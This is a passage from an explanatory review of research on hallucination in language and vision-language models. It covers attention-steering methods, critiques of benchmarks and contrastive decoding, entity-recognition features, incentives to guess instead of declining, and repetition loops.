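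CAI selects regions only weakly. It passes a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, through a sigmoid, so the multiplier can only range from 0.27 to 0.73 and every patch gets some increase. The choice of steps and layers may therefore matter more than the choice of regions, but Lei and colleagues report no version that gives all patches the same multiplier.

The table compares caption rates, in percent, for LLaVA models. "Unmodified" is each study's baseline. The studies used different decoding settings and length limits.

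| Method | Tested by | Unmodified | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | Huang and colleagues | 48.8 | 44.6 |
| OPERA | Yang and colleagues | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| PAI, greedy decoding | Liu and colleagues | 46.6 | 24.8 |
| PAI, sampling | Liu and colleagues | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| PAI | Lei and colleagues | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| Reduced text attention | Yang and colleagues | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| CAI | Lei and colleagues | 56.6 | 39.6 |

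OPERA and PAI both did worse when other researchers tested them. PAI may have done worse because it is sensitive to the value of α. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4 removed most of its benefit. None of these comparisons retested CAI or the reduction in text attention.

CAI also misses hallucinations that the model produces with low uncertainty. In one example, LLaVA described a plane that wasn't in the picture, but CAI didn't intervene because the model's uncertainty stayed below the threshold.

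### Gains from changing the balance of answers

Much of the evidence for methods of this kind comes from POPE, but Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that POPE scores can rise for reasons unrelated to hallucination. They examined contrastive decoding, which takes a model's predictions for the original input and subtracts its predictions for a degraded version. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), for example, degrades the image by adding noise. The table shows their results, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. GQA is another collection of labelled images.

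| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Unmodified | 87.1 | 39.2 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | Unmodified | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often in both cases. This helped where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had done so too often. With a noisy image, the model mostly answers "no", so subtracting those predictions favours "yes". Yin and colleagues report that adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible produced comparable gains.

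Their second explanation concerns sampling. Contrastive methods usually discard any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, often a tenth. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cut-off is then 9.1%, so "yes" is discarded and the model always answers "no", which is correct. Greedy decoding would also have chosen "no", without needing a second run.

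Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that the cut-off also accounts for most of the improvement in captions, and that replacing the subtraction with random noise gave equal or better scores. As in Lu and colleagues' tests on long documents, the model had the information it needed, since a probe inside LLaVA could tell whether an object was in the picture from layer 8 of 32. But VCD's adjustment was almost unrelated to this information, with an AUROC of 0.52 for separating wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

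Neither critique tested attention steering, and differences in sampling can't explain all of its gains, because PAI and the reduction in text attention both used greedy decoding and still improved on the greedy baseline. CAI's results on POPE are harder to interpret because most of the gain came with contrastive decoding. Attention steering alone raised LLaVA's average accuracy by 2.3 points, and the two methods together raised it by 8.9.

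Lei and colleagues don't report how often the model answered "yes", but this can be calculated from their accuracy and F1 figures because half the correct answers are "yes". On the adversarial COCO questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from about 61% to 50% with CAI, a shift in the opposite direction from VCD's. The model wrongly confirmed 17% of absent objects instead of 35%, and correctly confirmed 83% of present ones instead of 87%. This is a large improvement, but a model that simply needed more evidence to answer "yes" might have improved in a similar way. To rule this out, researchers would have to adjust the unmodified model until it answered "yes" equally often.

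### Larger and newer models

Yang and colleagues' method helped less in models that already made fewer errors. It lowered the caption rate in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 from 23.2% to 20.4%. Across the LLaVA models, they counted 42 heads with a strong role in inventing objects at 7 billion parameters, 37 at 13 billion and 10 at 34 billion. The largest model also processes images at a higher resolution, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

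Lei and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from February 2026. With their longer length limit, its caption rate was 36.2% unmodified, 37.2% with PAI and 29.8% with CAI. CAI's six-point improvement over the unmodified model is about twice the standard error for 500 images. With a limit of 64 tokens, CAI's advantage was two points, which could easily be chance. Only 8 of this model's 32 layers use softmax attention. The others keep a running summary of the text and image, so they have no weights on individual image tokens to raise. Lei and colleagues adjusted the gates in those layers instead, but the results were inconsistent.

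## Errors that more attention to the input does not prevent

Premise 6 is that neglected input causes a large part of the errors that matter. Benchmarks can't test this directly, because they count errors without recording their causes. They can measure how often models make errors when given a document that contains the answer, and how often they make errors when there is no document and better attention to one can't help.

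### Current rates with and without a document

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer from stored knowledge. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, while declining to answer costs nothing. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined answers)

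Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The definition of the net score suggests that it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, the remaining figures can be estimated from these.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
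| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. On the questions they didn't answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon mostly declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter from March, puts GPT-5.2 first on FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on a document, with 76.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Parametric, which tests stored knowledge, with 78.9%. A response about a document usually contains many claims, and an answer to a factual question only one, so the similar scores do not show that having a document makes no difference. If one unsupported claim is enough to fail a response, a model that supports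 97% of its claims will still fail about 26% of responses with ten independent claims. An unsupported claim can also be true, so a response can fail without containing a factual error.

The AA-Omniscience rates are even less comparable. GPT-5.2's 24% failure rate is a share of all responses, while Claude Fable 5.1's 69% is a share of only the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed.

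Neglect of the document could have caused errors in at most 24% of GPT-5.2's responses in that test. The true share is probably well below that, since Sun and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B had usually attended to the right passage when it hallucinated. On AA-Omniscience, no error comes from neglecting a document, although a model can still neglect part of the question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

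When the answer isn't in the input, a model can recall it, decline or make something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that influence this choice. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature at the last token of the name:

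separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the first rate minus the second. For unknown-name features, the subtraction is reversed. The most general features, which worked for all four kinds of name, were in the middle layers. One known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

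The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it turned a refusal about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, into an invented answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors they changed, so the experiment is better evidence of what these features can do than of what they normally do.

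*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports the paper's finding that the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that features for known names override this default, sometimes wrongly. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, until the researchers added a signal of familiarity. A review of the paper by the blogger ht0324, also titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the fact requested.

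These features also affect attention. In Gemma 2 2B, some later heads copy facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, and put more weight on known names than on unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown-name feature to a known name lowered this weight, while the known-name feature raised it.

This may explain why *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama-2 models answered factual questions more accurately when they attended more to the words that state the question's constraints. If someone asks for a film that Alfred Hitchcock released in 1958, for example, the constraints are the director and the year. The study used more than 40,000 prompts and models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and its detector could predict factual errors from attention patterns.

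If the model puts little weight on a name because it doesn't recognise it, raising the weight only makes the heads copy more from a vector that doesn't contain the fact. This doesn't help, and it may imitate recognition, so that the model invents an answer when it would otherwise have declined. More attention could help when the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this separately, because they changed the vector at the name and not just the attention weights.

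Acting on the model's uncertainty may be more useful. In another Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model had written anything. The feature was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A program could use a signal like this to search for a document or make the model decline to answer.

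### Concepts in pure noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tested an extreme case of missing information in *From Noise to Narrative*. They gave a vision transformer 1.3 million images of random noise and trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations. To identify what the resulting features represented, they checked which of 50,000 ordinary photographs activated each one most. Many features responded to a single recognisable kind of thing, and some could also change the model's classification of unrelated pictures. The researchers found these concepts in the model's internal activations; the model did not report seeing anything in the noise.

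A trained network may have few other directions available for representing an image, so noise would activate some of them anyway. The experiments with scrambled input are therefore more informative. When Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of a text, a small language model activated up to 81 more features per input, on average, than it did for the original text. The increase was smaller when they shuffled larger chunks and kept the words within each chunk in order. They conclude that models impose more structure as the input loses its own. Some of the extra features could also reflect the shuffled text itself, which changes subject from one word to the next.

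They then linked these features to hallucination. Gemma 2B-IT summarised 1,006 articles from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that tests how faithful summaries are, and another model scored each summary from 0 (no hallucination) to 1. The features active while Gemma read an article explained about 27% of the variation in the scores. These features are measured before Gemma writes the summary, so unlike the attention patterns many detectors use, they can't be the result of an error in it. But they may partly indicate that an article is hard to summarise.

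Suppressing ten of these features lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Because these summaries were chosen for being the worst, almost any change would tend to improve their average, so a comparison with suppressing ten random features would be important. Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, a popular account, presents the work as a way to "detect and eliminate hallucinations", which is hard to reconcile with a remaining score of 0.72. None of these experiments changed attention. When the input is pure noise, more attention could not improve accuracy because there are no facts to retrieve.

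### Why models guess instead of declining

Models could avoid many factual errors by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading discourage this.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, where a model learns to match the distribution of its training text. Even if that text contains no errors, a model that matches it well has to give plausible new statements some probability. To avoid false ones, it must in effect be able to tell true from false. The researchers turn this into a classification task with equal shares of valid statements and random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

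error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements. In the version for questions, |V| and |E| count the valid and wrong responses to each question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of statements and δ is 0.01, it must give wrong answers at least 18% of the time.

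Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Under the theory, the error rate on facts like this should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen.

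The proof does not depend on transformers or on next-word prediction, so no change to attention can remove this limit. The same framework also covers errors that attention can prevent. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the pronoun is too far back. If sentences with "she" and "he" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A transformer can avoid this error by attending to the pronoun.

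A model can also attend to the right tokens and still answer wrongly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in ten trials. The model received the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and more attention to these tokens doesn't show it their individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in steps, wrote out the letters and answered correctly.

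The second half of the argument concerns later training and evaluation. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing always scores at least as well as declining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

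p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 60% sure then expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should decline, whereas under ordinary grading it expects to gain 0.6.

The AA-Omniscience results show the incentive to guess, since Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first when only right answers count and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first when wrong answers lose points. But they don't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which new scoring rules reduced hallucination, and developers can already penalise wrong answers in training, however public benchmarks are scored. The wide range of hallucination rates suggests that some already do this. A confidence threshold also helps only if the model can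 estimate its chance of being right, because a model that is 95% confident in a false date will still give it.

According to the paper, the limit on pretrained models does not apply to finished products. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates. Whether a model declines to answer depends mainly on how its developers train it, and changing attention weights probably has little effect on that. If a document doesn't contain the answer, putting more weight on it might even make the model more likely to answer with a wrong name or date from the document.

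### Documents that are wrong or misleading

Closer attention to a document can also make a model repeat the document's mistakes, as when the supplied text gives the wrong year for Google's founding. Whether this matters depends on how often the document is right *when it disagrees with stored knowledge*. Let r be the share of such conflicts in which the document is right, s the share in which stored knowledge is right, and f the share in which the model follows the document. If f doesn't depend on which source is right, then

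accuracy in conflicts = f × r + (1 − f) × s

More attention to the document raises f, so it increases accuracy if r is greater than s and lowers it otherwise.

In a hypothetical case, documents are right 95% of the time, and the model's stored knowledge is right for 99% of famous facts and 50% of obscure ones. The two sources make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer. The table shows what happens if an intervention raises f from 0.6 to 0.9.

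| | Famous facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a conflict | 6% | 53% |
| Document right in a conflict | 16% | 90% |
| Stored knowledge right in a conflict | 83% | 5% |
| Accuracy in conflicts if f = 0.6 | 43% | 56% |
| Accuracy in conflicts if f = 0.9 | 23% | 82% |
| Change in accuracy over all questions | −1 point | +13 points |

Following the document more closely makes a model less accurate on famous facts, because when the document contradicts what the model learned about one in training, the document is usually wrong. But the document is nearly always right and these conflicts are rare, so the intervention does much more good than harm overall. It could easily do more harm than good if the documents were unreliable or written to deceive the model.

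Models already follow the context less often for well-known facts, as the earlier tests of knowledge conflicts showed. This helps when the document is wrong, but a uniform increase in attention to the document partly overrides it. Tests of grounding may not detect the harm, because they score agreement with the document and would count a copied mistake as a success.

A document can also mislead without containing a false statement, as the year of the repairs did in the bridge example. Fetching more documents may not solve the problem. *HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, remains hard for leading models even when they can search the web.

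### When the model copies its own output

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of its input, including the wrong ones. In the HalluHard benchmark's tasks that require citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, and 3% to 20% of incorrect references reappeared. HalluHard attributes the increase to models building on their own mistakes. In coding tasks, hallucinations became less common in later turns, as the requests became narrower.

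More attention to the whole conversation would presumably make such copying worse. More attention to a user's documents could help, but only if the program steering the model distinguishes them from the model's earlier answers.

A model can also copy itself within one response until it loops. Induction heads are an obvious suspect, since Olsson and colleagues point out that they tend to be good at repeating whole sequences. The dilution formula from earlier shows how a loop can strengthen itself. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, k of them are the next word in an earlier copy of the phrase, and each of these has a lead of 5 in attention score. Their combined weight is

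k × e⁵ / (k × e⁵ + 1,000 − k)

This is 0.13 with one earlier copy, 0.43 with five, and 0.75 with 20. Each repetition gives the head another place to copy from, which makes the next repetition more likely.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models waste computation, describes "Induction Head Toxicity", a 2025 theory by Wang and others. In this theory, loops occur when induction heads dominate the scores for the next token and suppress other heads' contributions. Their remedy, Induction Head Descaling, is designed to reduce that dominance. AARF does nearly the opposite by multiplying the output of copying heads to keep answers faithful to a document.

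Induction heads probably don't explain every loop. The survey also describes a second mechanism, which appears very early in training and doesn't rely on a dedicated circuit. Attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as line breaks, and the model keeps repeating itself even if nothing in the prompt encourages it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition. Weakening induction heads might therefore stop the loops they cause without affecting those caused by collapsed attention.

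The evidence from single neurons also varies between models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared neurons linked to repetition with induction heads found in the same repeating texts. In Gemma-2B, both were common in some of the same layers, but their locations did not match strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. Sharing a layer is also only weak evidence that two components work together.

It is also unclear how much repetitive output originates in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training data with explanations based on the trained network. Its main example of a data-based explanation is a 2023 study by Li and others, who trained GPT-2 on datasets sorted by how repetitive they were and found that repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the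 output. They also blocked some of the attention to repeated words during training to test whether the relationship was causal. The two explanations overlap, because the amount of repetition in the training data also affects whether induction heads form.

Both remedies weaken a model's ability to copy earlier text, which it needs in order to use a document. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites Bansal and others (2023), who removed attention heads one by one, starting with those that copied least well, and found that the model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removal. If copying is spread this widely, weakening a few heads may not stop a repetition loop, and weakening many could make the model worse at reporting what its input contains.
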